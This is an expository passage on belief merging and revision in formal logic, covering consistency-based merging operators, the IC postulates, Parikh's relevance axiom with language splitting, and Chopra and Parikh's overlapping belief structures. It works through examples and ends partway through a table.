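Baral, Kraus and colleagues set out the general method in 1992 in *Combining Knowledge Bases Consisting of First-Order Theories*. Given a pool of statements and an integrity constraint, they look for every subset that is consistent with the constraint but would become inconsistent with it if any other statement from the pool were added. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every such subset combined with the constraint, while a bold reasoner picks one subset and believes all of it.

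Their main example is a shooting with two witnesses. John says the murderer wore an orange coat and no hat. Bill says the murderer wore a dark coat and no hat and drove off in a pink Mercedes. The constraints include that the murderer wore only one coat, that Jeff's coat is orange and that Ed's is black. Each maximal subset leaves out one of the two coat statements. The cautious conclusion is that the murderer wore no hat, drove a pink Mercedes and was either Jeff or Ed. Baral and colleagues compare this to the standard of reasonable doubt, under which a court could convict neither man.

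The two testimonies conflict only because of the constraints, since the testimonies alone don't rule out two coats. A shortcut discussed in the same paper is to find the maximal consistent subsets of the pool first and then discard those that violate the constraints. It fails here because the only maximal consistent subset is the entire pool, which violates the constraints, so discarding it leaves nothing. Baral and colleagues recommend the shortcut only as a forecast when time is short.

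"Maximal" can also refer to the number of statements. Take the pool {d, ¬d, d → e, d → ¬e}. Three consistent subsets cannot be extended without becoming inconsistent: {¬d, d → e, d → ¬e}, {d, d → e} and {d, d → ¬e}. Maximality by inclusion keeps all three, which leaves d open, while maximality by number keeps only the first, which has three statements, so ¬d follows. Baral and colleagues justify counting by assuming that experts make few mistakes, so the best subset discards as few statements as possible. Counting doesn't help with vaccine A, where both subsets contain four statements because the pool contains a only once, however many experts hold it.

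Finding the subsets can take a long time. A pool of n statements and their negations has 2ⁿ maximal consistent subsets, so twenty yes-or-no disputes produce more than a million. According to *Disjunctive Merging*, deciding what follows from the merged base can be harder than for the usual distance-based operators. Chacón and Pino Pérez (2012), in *Exploring the rationality of some syntactic merging operators (extended version)*, obtain polynomial-time operators by restricting bases to facts and if-then rules and inferring only by forward chaining. The results of these operators still depend on how the bases are written.

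### The effect of wording

The first section described how {a, b} merged with {¬b} keeps a, while {a ∧ b} merged with {¬b} loses it. To derive the failure of IC3, we join the maximal consistent subsets with "or", which gives a formula for exactly what follows from all of them:

- From {a, b} and {¬b}, the result is (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b), which is equivalent to a.
- From {a ∧ b} and {¬b}, the result is (a ∧ b) ∨ ¬b, which is equivalent to a ∨ ¬b.

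World 00 satisfies the second formula but not the first. The two profiles are equivalent base by base and the constraint is trivial in both cases, so IC3 requires equivalent results.

The share experts from the first section show that the result can depend heavily on whether a forecast is written as one statement or two. If the optimist writes p ∧ q and the pessimist ¬p ∧ ¬q, each forecast is a maximal consistent subset and the result is 11 or 00. If they write {p, q} and {¬p, ¬q}, there are four maximal subsets, one for each world, and the merged base contains no information about either share. If only the optimist writes two separate statements, maximality by number selects 11 alone, since {p, q} has two members and {¬p ∧ ¬q} has one. Counting statements therefore violates IC4 as well, and a source can prevail by splitting its view into more statements.

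Konieczny and colleagues point out that letting wording matter is an easy way to give explicit beliefs priority over those that merely follow from them. On this reading, an expert who lists a and b separately wants b to survive if a turns out to be false, while one who writes a ∧ b wants the two accepted or rejected together. The drawback, they add, is that the comma between statements becomes a connective whose effect does not depend on truth values alone. This argument for letting wording matter is reasonable if the sources know the convention and follow it. It is weak for databases, where the division into statements may only reflect the layout of a form.

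### Keeping what nobody disputes

The method's main merit is that it keeps every statement that takes part in no conflict. A set of statements is a minimal conflict if it is inconsistent with the constraint but removing any one statement makes it consistent. Suppose that a statement s belongs to no minimal conflict, and let M be any maximal consistent subset. If M did not contain s, adding s would make it inconsistent, so M together with s would contain a minimal conflict. That conflict must include s, because M alone is consistent. This contradicts the assumption, so every maximal consistent subset contains s.

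In the vaccine example the only minimal conflict is {a, ¬a}, so b, b → c and d are safe.

This gives a form of relevance that the nine postulates do not guarantee. In the first section's example, news about shares (¬p) could make a source lose its belief about the weather (q). Pooling keeps q if the source writes its beliefs as {p, q}, but loses q along with p if the source writes {p ∧ q}. The protection therefore depends on how the source divides its beliefs into statements, whereas Parikh's axiom, discussed in the next section, relies on a splitting of the language that does not depend on wording.

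Dividing the bases finely can protect one statement from a dispute about another, but it can also lose a belief that all the sources share. According to *Disjunctive Merging*, the main argument for formula-based operators is that they keep whatever all the sources imply, provided that at least one source is compatible with the constraint. This holds if each source supplies a single formula, because every maximal subset then contains at least one complete base. It can fail if bases contain several statements. Both share experts imply p ↔ q, meaning that the shares move together, but once they list their forecasts separately, {p, ¬q} is one of the maximal subsets and the merged result no longer implies p ↔ q.

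### Who said what

Pooling discards the record of which source held which statement, so if a hundred experts held a and one denied it, vaccine A would still be undecided. The method violates IC6 for the same reason, as the first section's argument about arbitration implies. Merging {a} with {¬a} leaves a undecided, and adding a second source {a} does not change the result.

IC8 fails for a different reason. Suppose a single source holds {x, y, z}, and the constraint permits only the worlds 110, 100 and 001. World 110 keeps x and y, world 001 keeps z, and world 100 keeps only x, so the result is 110 or 001. If the constraint then also excludes 110, the result is 100 or 001. World 100 is now selected even though 001, which was selected before, is still permitted. IC8 requires all the worlds to be ranked on one scale, but inclusion doesn't provide such a ranking because neither {x} nor {z} includes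 the other.

*On the difference between merging knowledge bases and combining them* (Konieczny, 2000) proposes a repair that takes the sources into account. The method first finds the maximal consistent subsets, as before, and then keeps only those that best fit the original bases. Fit can be measured in three ways: by the number of bases a subset is consistent with, by the total number of statements on which it differs from the bases (those in one but not the other), or by the total number of statements it shares with them. The results for the vaccines are as follows.

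| Subset | Compatible bases | Total difference | Total overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b, b → c, d} | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| {¬a, b, b → c, d} | 1 | 14 | 5 |

All three measures select the first subset, so the merged base now implies that all four vaccines are effective. The overlap measure, the easiest to check, counts each statement once for every expert who holds it, so the first subset scores 3 for a, 2 for b, and 1 each for b → c and d.

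Konieczny and Pino Pérez list which postulates each measure gains and loses. All the versions satisfy IC0, IC1, IC2 and IC7. The last column covers the majority postulate from the previous section.

| Selection | IC3 | IC4 | IC5 | IC6 | IC8 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (keep every subset) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Most compatible bases | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
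| Smallest difference | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest overlap | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The overlap measure regains the most postulates because it scores every world by the number of statements it makes true, counted source by source. These scores rank all worlds, and they add up when profiles join. But the measure loses IC4 because it favours sources that write more statements. If the optimist writes {p, q} and the pessimist {¬p ∧ ¬q}, the optimist's forecast scores 2 and the pessimist's scores 1. The difference measure gives each forecast 3, so they stay tied. None of the measures restores IC3. When {a, b} or {a ∧ b} is merged with {¬b}, every measure leaves the competing subsets tied, so the result is still a for {a, b} and a ∨ ¬b for {a ∧ b}.

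### A defence of ignoring the majority

Liberatore (2021), in *Merging with unknown reliability*, argues that plain pooling needs no repair if nobody knows how reliable the sources are. Unknown reliability differs from equal reliability. Suppose two sources rate the implausibility of scenarios A, B and C. The first rates them 3, 1 and 0, and the second rates them 0, 1 and 3. With equal weights, B wins with the lowest total, 2, against 3 for each of the others. If we then learn that the first source is twice as reliable, B and C tie at 3 and A has 6. This information is compatible with everything known before, yet it makes the answer less definite. Liberatore concludes that assuming equal weights was unjustified.

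The alternative is to try every combination of positive weights and keep each world that wins under at least one of them. Liberatore proves that, with the drastic distance and one formula per source, this gives exactly the disjunction of the maximal consistent subsets. If a world satisfies a maximal set of formulas, we can make it win by giving those formulas very large weights. A world can't win under any positive weights if another permitted world satisfies all the same formulas and more.

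For the vaccines, this means expert 3 might be more reliable than the other three together. But the theorem doesn't quite support the pooled result above. If each expert's base counts as one formula, the result is (a ∧ b ∧ c) ∨ (¬a ∧ d), which settles none of the four vaccines. To recover b, c and d, we have to treat each statement as a separate source. This assumes that an expert may be right about one vaccine and wrong about another, which is plausible. Allowing unlimited weights is harder to accept, because one dissenter can then block any number of experts, even with no sign that the dissenter knows more.

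### Merging by matching atoms

Delgrande and Schaub (2005), in *A Consistency-Based Framework for Merging Knowledge Bases*, also maximise consistency, but without depending on wording. They give each source its own copy of every atom, so that source 1's beliefs are about a₁ and b₁ and source 2's are about a₂ and b₂. The bases then cannot contradict one another. Next they add equivalences such as a₁ ↔ a₂ until no more can be added consistently. A statement belongs to the merged base if, for every maximal set of equivalences, its copy in each source's vocabulary follows from the bases and those equivalences.

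For {a, b} and {¬b}, we start with a₁, b₁ and ¬b₂. We can add a₁ ↔ a₂ but not b₁ ↔ b₂. Both a₁ and a₂ then follow, so the merged base is a. Since a₁ ∧ b₁ has the same consequences as a₁ and b₁ separately, replacing {a, b} with {a ∧ b} gives the same result, so IC3 holds.

A second operator, called projection, matches the sources' atoms with a common set of atoms instead of with one another. The share experts agree on neither atom, so the first operator adds no equivalences and returns 11 or 00. Projection can match each share with either expert's forecast, which gives four combinations and so allows all four worlds. Delgrande and Schaub find projection's answer plausible if the shares move independently, and the first operator's answer plausible if one analyst is highly reliable but nobody knows which.

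The first operator avoids the trade-off in pooling. It keeps p ↔ q for the share experts, and it keeps q when merging p ∧ q with a source that believes ¬p. However, every world in its result satisfies at least one source, so unlike projection, it cannot accommodate a constraint that contradicts all the sources.

Neither operator follows majorities. Both accept vaccines B, C and D and leave A open, as pooling does, and both violate IC6. Konieczny and Pino Pérez object that a belief held by every source but one will not be in the result. Delgrande and Schaub consider the loss of IC6 reasonable for an operator that isn't meant to follow majorities, but they also describe a variant of projection that does, by matching atoms only in groups that contain more than half of the sources. With groups of three, experts 1, 2 and 4 can match their copies of a with the common atom and expert 3 cannot, so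 the variant accepts vaccine A.

Delgrande and Schaub also list IC8 among the postulates that projection satisfies, but the earlier counterexample applies to projection too. With a single source that believes x ∧ y ∧ z, projection selects 110 and 001 under the first constraint and 100 and 001 under the second. Their approach also doesn't require less computation than pooling, since deciding whether a statement holds under every maximal set of equivalences is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

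Projection still depends on the choice of atoms. Suppose the share experts describe the market with p and a new atom r, where r means that the two shares move together. The optimist now believes p ∧ r and the pessimist ¬p ∧ r. They agree on r, so projection keeps it and returns 11 or 00 in the old notation. With the original atoms, it left all four worlds open.

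## Two unrelated disputes: keeping one topic from changing another

The AGM postulates for revision do not require an agent to keep beliefs that are unrelated to new information. Suppose an agent believes statement a, about where the agent's children are, and statement c, about an election in India, and then learns that a is false. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, objects that the agent can then give up c as well without violating any postulate, even though the two subjects are unrelated.

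In trivial revision, the extreme case, the agent adds the new statement if it is compatible with the old beliefs, and otherwise discards all of them and keeps only the new statement. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision*, note that this rule satisfies all eight AGM postulates. Some operator that moves from a ∧ c to ¬a ∧ ¬c also satisfies them, even though it reverses an opinion that the new information did not address.

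Others share Parikh's intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) uses it against severe withdrawal, a proposed rule for giving up beliefs. In its example, a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she can't give up without losing the other.

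### Dividing beliefs by topic

To state a rule against such effects, Parikh first defines when beliefs are about separate topics. A language splitting for a belief base K divides the atoms into groups such that K is equivalent to a conjunction of statements, each using atoms from only one group. For the atoms p, q, r and s, the base p ∧ (q ∨ r) has the splitting {p}, {q, r}, {s}, where s forms its own group because the agent has no beliefs about it. The division {p, q, r}, {s} is a coarser splitting of the same base.

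Whether a division is a splitting depends only on the models of K. Suppose two worlds satisfy K, and a third copies the first world on one group of atoms and the second world on the other group. The two groups split K exactly when every world built this way also satisfies K. The groups {q} and {r} do not split q ∨ r, because its models include 10 and 01, and copying q from the second and r from the first gives 00, which makes q ∨ r false.

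Parikh proves that every K has a unique finest splitting, which refines all the others. The proof uses the same mixing of worlds. Suppose K splits into groups L₁ and L₂, and also into M₁ and M₂. We want to show that their four overlaps split K too. We pick a model of K for each overlap.

1. Build a world u that copies the model for L₁ ∩ M₁ on L₁ and the model for L₂ ∩ M₁ on L₂. It satisfies K because L₁ and L₂ split K.
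2. Build v in the same way from the models for L₁ ∩ M₂ and L₂ ∩ M₂.
3. Copy u on M₁ and v on M₂. The result satisfies K because M₁ and M₂ split K, and it agrees with each of the four models on its own overlap.

Any two splittings therefore have a common refinement that is itself a splitting, so there can't be two different finest ones. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) extended the theorem to infinite sets of statements.

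### Parikh's relevance axiom

Suppose K is equivalent to x ∧ y, where x and y have no atoms in common, and the new statement φ uses only atoms from x's group. Axiom (P) then requires

K ∗ φ ≡ (x ∘ φ) ∧ y,

where ∗ revises the whole base and ∘ is a revision operator for x's part of the language. An agent who believes a ∧ c and learns ¬a must end up with ¬a ∧ c. Trivial revision violates the axiom because it returns ¬a alone. It also makes the order of unrelated news matter. If an agent who believes p ∧ q hears p and then ¬q, only ¬q remains, but in the opposite order the agent ends up believing p ∧ ¬q.

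The axiom has a weak and a strong reading, which Peppas, Williams, Chopra and Foo distinguished in 2015. In Parikh's example, an agent believes that one country, Saturnia, is hot and another, Urania, is cold, then learns that their climates are similar and has to give up one of the two beliefs. The weak reading requires only that beliefs about other topics, such as the election, survive. The agent may still conclude that both countries are hot if it expects the government to win, and that both are cold if it expects the government to lose. The strong reading also forbids this dependence, because ∘ must give the same result whatever y is.

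Peppas and colleagues also translated both readings into conditions on the agent's ranking of worlds. Let Diff(K, w) contain every group of the finest splitting on which the world w contradicts K. An AGM operator satisfies the weak reading exactly when its rankings meet two conditions:

- **Q1.** If Diff(K, w) is a proper part of Diff(K, w′), and the two worlds agree on every atom in Diff(K, w), then w ranks strictly above w′.
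- **Q2.** If Diff(K, w) and Diff(K, w′) are the same, and the two worlds agree on every atom in them, then w and w′ tie.

Let K = a ∧ c. World 01, where a is false and c is true, contradicts K only about a, while world 00 contradicts it about both atoms. Both worlds agree on a, so Q1 ranks 01 ahead of 00, and an agent who learns ¬a keeps c. Q2 prevents the agent from acquiring unsupported beliefs. If K is just a, Q2 makes 01 and 00 tie, so learning ¬a leaves c open.

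The strong reading adds a condition, Q3, that connects the rankings for different bases. If we rank each assignment of truth values to x's atoms by the best complete world that extends it, Q3 requires this ranking to be the same whether the agent believes x ∧ y or only x. In *Strong Syntax Splitting for Iterated Belief Revision*, Kern-Isberner and Brewka extend splitting to whole epistemic states, which repeated revision requires.

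Aravanis and colleagues found equivalent conditions for two other standard constructions of revision. One ranks beliefs by entrenchment, or how reluctant the agent is to give them up. An agent who learns ¬a keeps c exactly when a ∨ c is more entrenched than a. The relevance conditions guarantee this ranking because a ∨ c has two independent grounds, a and c, while a has only one.

Dalal's revision operator satisfies the axiom in its strong form. It selects the models of φ with the smallest Hamming distance to the nearest model of K. If K is x ∧ y, any model of x combines with any model of y, so we can find the nearest model separately for each group of atoms, and a world's distance to K is its distance to x plus its distance to y. Since φ restricts only x's atoms, we can always make the second distance zero without increasing the first. The selected worlds therefore all satisfy y and are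 as close to x as any model of φ can be. The calculation for x's atoms doesn't involve y, as the strong form requires. *Revision Operators With Compact Representations* (2023) includes a proof of (P) for a family of operators that contains Dalal's.

Parikh proved only that (P) is compatible with the first six AGM postulates, and doubted the last two, which concern conjunctions. In one example, an agent believes that they can reach a place only if the path is clear, and firmly believes that their grandmother isn't taking flying lessons. On hearing "the path is blocked or she is taking lessons", the agent concludes that the path is blocked and that they won't get there. On then hearing "the path is clear or she is taking lessons", the agent concludes that the path is clear. Yet the two statements together imply that the grandmother is taking lessons, and the agent would have believed this on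 hearing both at once. The last two postulates restrict the result only when the second statement is compatible with the beliefs formed after the first. Here it contradicts those beliefs, so the example does not refute the postulates. Dalal's operator satisfies all eight postulates along with (P), and Peppas and colleagues proved that they are compatible in general.

### The same requirement for several sources

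Suppose now that the atoms divide into two topics and that every source's base is a conjunction Aᵢ ∧ Bᵢ, with Aᵢ about the first topic and Bᵢ about the second. A source with no opinion on a topic contributes ⊤ there. The constraint μ divides in the same way into μ₁ ∧ μ₂. The natural counterpart of Parikh's axiom is

Δμ(E) ≡ Δμ₁(E₁) ∧ Δμ₂(E₂),

where E₁ collects the parts about the first topic and E₂ the parts about the second. Merging everything at once should give the same result as merging each topic separately and putting the two results together. With one source and a constraint about only one topic, this relevance condition becomes the strong form of (P).

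The belief merging literature appears to contain no axiom of this kind. None of the eighteen voting properties that Haret, Pfandler and Woltran tested is equivalent to it. Konieczny and Marquis study a different kind of independence, asking when the result should ignore models of the bases that contradict the constraint, which matters if the constraint states a physical law. Perrussel and others propose a merging distance that accounts for how important each atom is to a base. Neither condition prevents a dispute about one topic from affecting another.

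The Hamming sum satisfies the relevance condition. Write a world as (u, v), with u giving the truth values for the first topic and v those for the second. As with Dalal's operator, the distance from (u, v) to the base Aᵢ ∧ Bᵢ is

d(u, Aᵢ) + d(v, Bᵢ).

Summing over all sources gives a total of D₁(u) + D₂(v), where D₁ depends only on the first topic and D₂ only on the second. The constraint allows any u that satisfies μ₁ with any v that satisfies μ₂, so the total is smallest exactly when D₁(u) and D₂(v) are each as small as possible, that is, when u is a best result for the first topic and v is a best result for the second.

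Merging each topic separately also reduces computation. With twenty atoms split evenly into five topics, a program can compare 5 × 16 = 80 partial worlds instead of more than a million complete ones. Parikh makes the same point about belief revision.

The drastic distance violates the condition. Three hospital units hold records on a patient, where a means that the patient has a penicillin allergy and c means that the patient has diabetes. The first unit records that the patient has both, the second records that the patient has diabetes but not the allergy, and the third records that the patient does not have diabetes and has no information about the allergy.

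| World (a, c) | Unit 1: a ∧ c | Unit 2: ¬a ∧ c | Unit 3: ¬c | Hamming sum | Drastic sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 00 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

(The three middle columns give Hamming distances.) When the drastic operator merges only the diabetes claims, two units outvote one and the result is c. When it merges the complete records, each world satisfies exactly one unit, so all four worlds tie and the result no longer implies c. The first two units still agree on diabetes, but no world can satisfy both because they disagree about the allergy. The Hamming sum gives c and leaves the allergy undecided, whether it merges the complete records or each topic separately.

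The drastic operator can even lose a belief that nobody disputes, as it did with vaccine D in the previous section. With a single source, it is equivalent to trivial revision, because when no permitted world satisfies the base, all permitted worlds are at distance 1.

GMAX with the Hamming distance does better on this point. If the sources' beliefs about a topic are compatible with one another and with the constraint, GMAX never selects a world that departs from them, because such a world increases at least one source's distance and reduces none. GMAX also passes Parikh's original test, because with a single source it is Dalal's operator, and it fails only when there are two disputes.

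Suppose one source believes a ∧ b ∧ c and another believes ¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c, where a and b form one topic and c forms the other. The sources disagree on the first topic just as the two share experts did, so GMAX concludes that exactly one of a and b is true. They tie on the second topic, which leaves c open. The combined result should therefore allow the worlds 101, 100, 011 and 010.

When GMAX merges both topics at once, 111 and 000 have distances 3 and 0, and the other six worlds have distances 2 and 1. GMAX therefore selects all six, including 110, where a and b are both true, and 001, where both are false. The dispute over c thus removes the conclusion that exactly one of a and b is true. GMIN fails on the same profile by adding a conclusion. It returns a ↔ b and leaves c open when it merges the topics separately, but its joint result contains only 111 and 000, so c must have the same truth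 value as a and b.

The drastic operator, GMAX and GMIN satisfy IC0 to IC8 but violate relevance, so the IC postulates do not imply relevance. The Hamming sum satisfies both the postulates and relevance, so the two are compatible.

Among the consistency-based methods, pooling satisfies the condition if every written statement is about only one topic. Each maximal consistent subset of the pool then combines a maximal consistent subset for the first topic with one for the second. Delgrande and Schaub's projection operator satisfies the condition however the bases are written, for a similar reason. Their other operator, which matches the sources' atoms with one another, violates it. For the two share experts, it returns 11 or 00, while merging each share separately also allows 10 and 01.

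### Whether one topic may compensate for another

The example of the share experts also shows what we give up by requiring relevance. One expert believes p ∧ q and the other ¬p ∧ ¬q. If each share is its own topic, the first dispute is between p and ¬p, and IC1 and IC4 together require the result to leave p open. The same applies to q. The relevance condition then requires the result to allow all four worlds, so only the cautious investor's answer remains of the three in the first section.

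Both experts believe p ↔ q, but the result does not imply it, so no operator that satisfies IC1, IC4 and relevance can guarantee unanimity on formulas. An operator also cannot satisfy IC0 to IC8, relevance and the arbitration postulate together. Under relevance, the optimist prefers 10 to 00, the pessimist prefers 10 to 11, and 11 and 00 tie for the pair. Arbitration then requires 10 to rank above both, but relevance leaves all three tied. Every IC operator that favours middle positions in this way must therefore violate relevance somewhere, as GMAX does.

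A defender of GMAX can answer that the topics should affect one another, because a source that loses on one deserves a concession on another. In the example with a, b and c, the first source gets its way on a and b in world 110, and the second gets its way on c. If the sources are co-owners of a block of flats and the atoms stand for a pool, a tennis court and a car park, this is an ordinary compromise. If each question were decided separately, the same owner could lose every time.

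Compensation across topics can overturn a majority under the harmonic Hamming operator of Haret and colleagues, which is designed to give minorities proportional influence. Suppose three sources believe a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ d and a fourth believes that all four atoms are false. There is no constraint, and each atom is a separate topic. If each topic is merged separately, the majority wins and all four atoms are true. If the topics are merged together, making all four atoms true scores 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 6.25, and making two of them false scores 6. Making exactly one false scores highest, at 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 1 = 6.5, so the merged result is that exactly one atom is false, with no indication of which.

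That may be a fair way to settle four spending decisions, but it is indefensible for four unrelated facts. Each fact has three sources in its favour and one against, and no evidence suggests that exactly one majority is wrong. Compensation is a reason to give up relevance when the bases contain goals, but not when they contain beliefs.

When the bases contain beliefs, a better reason to let topics interact is that a source's errors on one topic can be evidence about its reliability on another. If two witnesses contradict a third about the car, the street and the time, the third's description of the suspect's hat also becomes less credible. This effect is the opposite of compensation, because a source that loses on other topics should count for less. The drastic distance takes it to an extreme, letting one error discredit everything a source believes. To use this evidence sensibly, a method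 needs some estimate of how errors on different topics are related, and a profile of belief bases does not contain one. Without such an estimate, relevance is the more reasonable default for factual beliefs.

### Beliefs that do not split

Parikh's axiom applies only when beliefs on the two topics are separate, so one belief that connects them can stop it from applying. *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Peppas, 2018) gives the example of someone who believes that Daphne has a Honda or an iPhone. This belief cannot be split into one about cars and one about phones. Delgrande and Peppas argue that if Daphne turns out to have a different car, beliefs about her phone should not change.

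The example needs a small change. The news is compatible with the old belief, so every AGM operator adds it to that belief, and the result implies that Daphne has an iPhone. Suppose instead that we believe she has either a Honda and an iPhone or a Toyota and a Pixel, and then learn that she has neither car, which contradicts the old belief. It seems reasonable to keep believing that she has an iPhone or a Pixel, but (P) does not require this because the four atoms form a single group. (P) therefore permits trivial revision, which discards the belief about phones.

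The opposite problem also occurs. Suppose we believe that Alice and Bob were both at a party, a ∧ b. If they are strangers, learning that Alice was absent should not affect our belief about Bob. If they are a couple who always go out together, we should also give up b. But adding the couple's habit, a ↔ b, to a ∧ b gives an equivalent base, so the finest splitting separates Alice from Bob in both cases, and (P) requires us to keep b even for the couple. Delgrande and Peppas conclude that what an agent happens to believe does not determine which topics are relevant to each other.

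One proposal is to state independence separately, as part of the agent's epistemic state. An independence assertion has the form σ →→ Y, where σ is a statement and Y is a set of atoms, and it means that the topic Y is independent of everything else as long as the agent believes σ. If the agent then learns something about Y that contradicts its current beliefs K, its revised beliefs consist of a new view about Y plus everything that K implied about the other atoms. For example, an assertion that cars are independent of phones protects the belief "an iPhone or a Pixel" when the agent revises its beliefs about cars. We would make such an assertion for the strangers at the party but not for the couple.

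The statement σ specifies the context in which the independence holds. In another example, John and Mary both live within earshot of a fire alarm and are likely to phone if it sounds. If there is no alarm, whether John phones is independent of whether Mary does, since they don't know each other, so σ in this assertion is "no alarm".

The weak form of (P) is a special case. Delgrande and Peppas prove that an AGM operator satisfies it for a base K exactly when the operator respects the unconditional independence of every topic made up of groups from K's finest splitting. They ask users to list what is irrelevant rather than what is relevant because a forgotten assertion then does less harm, only leaving the agent with less guidance.

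Such assertions can change the result even for Dalal's operator. In the example about Daphne, Dalal's operator keeps "an iPhone or a Pixel" without any assertion. But suppose the agent believes that exactly one of a, b and c is true, and then learns a ∧ b. World 110, where c is false, is at distance 1 from the old beliefs and world 111 is at distance 2, so the result of Dalal's operator implies ¬c. If {a, b} is independent of c, the result should leave c open, because the old beliefs did not settle whether c is true.

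*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) instead changes the level at which relevance applies. It deals with belief update, in which the world itself has changed and the agent modifies each possible world separately. In the standard example, from Katsuno and Mendelzon, either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. A robot then makes sure that the book is on the floor. Under revision, the agent would conclude that the magazine is on the table, even though moving the book could not have put it there. Update should start from each possibility. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty, and if the magazine was, it is still there.

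Aravanis shows that some operators satisfying Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update still move the magazine onto the table. The weak form of (P), translated to update, prevents this by requiring each possible world to keep its values for all atoms that the new information doesn't concern. This requirement applies even though the agent's belief about the book and the magazine doesn't split, because a single world assigns each atom its own truth value and so always splits. It is equivalent to a requirement on individual sentences.

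For revision, Aravanis (2023) generalises Parikh's criterion (P) to relevance at the sentential level, which concerns single sentences rather than whole compartments of beliefs. The generalised criterion applies to every belief set, including those that do not split. Dalal's operator fully satisfies (P) but satisfies the generalised criterion only to a certain extent.

The limitation is more serious for merging than for revision, because the condition above applies only if every base and the constraint split along the same line. If ninety-nine sources keep two topics separate and one believes a → c, the condition no longer guarantees anything. Merging only what each base implies about each topic would enforce the separation but lose legitimate conclusions. Suppose one source believes a and another believes a → c. Nothing conflicts, so IC2 requires the merged base to contain c. But the second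 source implies nothing about a alone or c alone, so merging the topics separately would give only a. Delgrande and Peppas avoid the corresponding problem in revision by applying their assertions only when new information contradicts the old beliefs. A broader relevance condition for merging would need a similar restriction.

### The choice of atoms

Even when beliefs split, how they split depends on which statements we treat as atomic. In Parikh's example, two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together. Their parent believes that they are together and not yet home, and then learns that Uma is home. Under (P), whether the parent should conclude that Vikram is home too depends on the choice of atoms.

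- If the atoms are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", the parent's beliefs split into one about each child. The parent must keep the belief that Vikram is not home.
- If the atoms are "Uma is home" and "either both children are home or neither is", the parent must keep the second belief and conclude that Vikram is home.

The initial beliefs and the news are the same in both cases, but the conclusions contradict each other, so no consistent result can satisfy (P) for both sets of atoms.

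Parikh treats this as a freedom to choose whichever atoms suit the situation, but Makinson (2009), in *Propositional relevance through letter-sharing*, treats it as a limitation of the whole approach. Relevance based on the finest splitting does not depend on wording, because equivalent bases have the same finest splitting, but it still depends on the language. Makinson notes that the same is likely true of any concept that gives atoms a special role, such as the closed-world assumption, which treats every fact missing from a database as false. He leaves open whether to abandon all such concepts or accept them as useful, particularly in computing.

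The Hamming sum has the same problem as projection. It loses the share experts' common belief that the shares will move together, unless that statement is itself an atom. In that case, relevance and unanimity no longer conflict in this example.

Makinson also questions whether a rational agent should always respect relevance of this kind. Suppose an agent believes p ↔ q and q, and regards p ↔ q as more basic. If the agent has to give up p, it can reasonably keep p ↔ q and give up q, even though the finest splitting treats p and q as unrelated. To allow for such cases, Makinson adds a list of pairs of atoms that belong together for reasons outside logic. Every base then has a unique finest splitting among those that keep each listed pair in one group. If the parent lists the two children's whereabouts as a pair, (P) no longer requires the parent to believe that Vikram is still out. It doesn't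 require the parent to believe that he is home either, so the parent still needs a ranking that makes "they are together" harder to give up.

*Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) takes the opposite approach and extends protection to splittings that appear only after a change of atoms. Its postulate, Language Independent P, is meant to let an agent translate its beliefs into a vocabulary in which they split, and revise them in a way that respects that splitting. Ordinary (P) is the case in which the translation changes nothing. The agent must still choose a vocabulary, because respecting every possible translation at once would require the parent to believe both that Vikram is home and that he is not.

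## One agent with conflicting compartments: the belief structures of Chopra and Parikh

Language splitting can keep topics apart only if an agent's beliefs are consistent. The groups of atoms in a splitting don't overlap, so beliefs that are consistent within each topic are also consistent together. All contradictory bases are equivalent, so the models of a contradictory base give no information about its topics. Yet people often contradict themselves without noticing, because they rarely think about the conflicting beliefs at the same time. *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision* (Chopra and Parikh, 1999) describes such an agent by letting the groups overlap.

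### Overlapping compartments

A belief structure, or B-structure, is a collection of pairs (L₁, T₁), …, (Lₙ, Tₙ), one for each compartment of the agent's beliefs. Each vocabulary Lᵢ is a set of atoms, and together the vocabularies cover all the atoms. Each theory Tᵢ contains everything expressible in Lᵢ that follows from the finitely many statements the agent explicitly accepts in that compartment. Each theory is consistent, but the theories may contradict one another.

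Chopra's doctoral thesis, *Belief Structures and Sequences* (2000), develops the model in detail and measures overlap and conflict with two numbers. A structure has overlap k if no atom occurs in more than k vocabularies, and it is m-consistent if any m of its theories are jointly consistent. Overlap allows finer divisions than splitting does. For example, the base (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬q ∨ r) cannot be split into smaller groups, but with overlap 2 it divides into p ∨ q and ¬q ∨ r.

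Suppose Maria has beliefs about work, a holiday and her garden. Let r mean that her report is due on Friday, f that her flight leaves on Friday, o that she will be in the office on Friday, d that the garden is dry and w that it needs watering.

| Compartment | Vocabulary | Accepted statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | r, o | r, r → o |
| Holiday | f, o | f, f → ¬o |
| Garden | d, w | d → w |

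Only o occurs in two compartments. The work beliefs imply o and the holiday beliefs imply ¬o, so the structure is 1-consistent but not 2-consistent.

### Answering a question

To find out whether the agent believes a statement α, the model proceeds in three steps.

1. Find the smallest set of atoms that can express α or something equivalent to it. For p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), this set contains only p.
2. Pool the theories of all compartments whose vocabularies contain at least one of these atoms.
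3. If the pool is consistent, answer yes if it implies α, no if it implies ¬α and neither if it implies neither of them. If the pool is inconsistent, answer both.

These are the truth values of Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, but reasoning inside a consistent pool remains classical. Maria's beliefs produce all four answers.

| Question | Compartments consulted | Answer |
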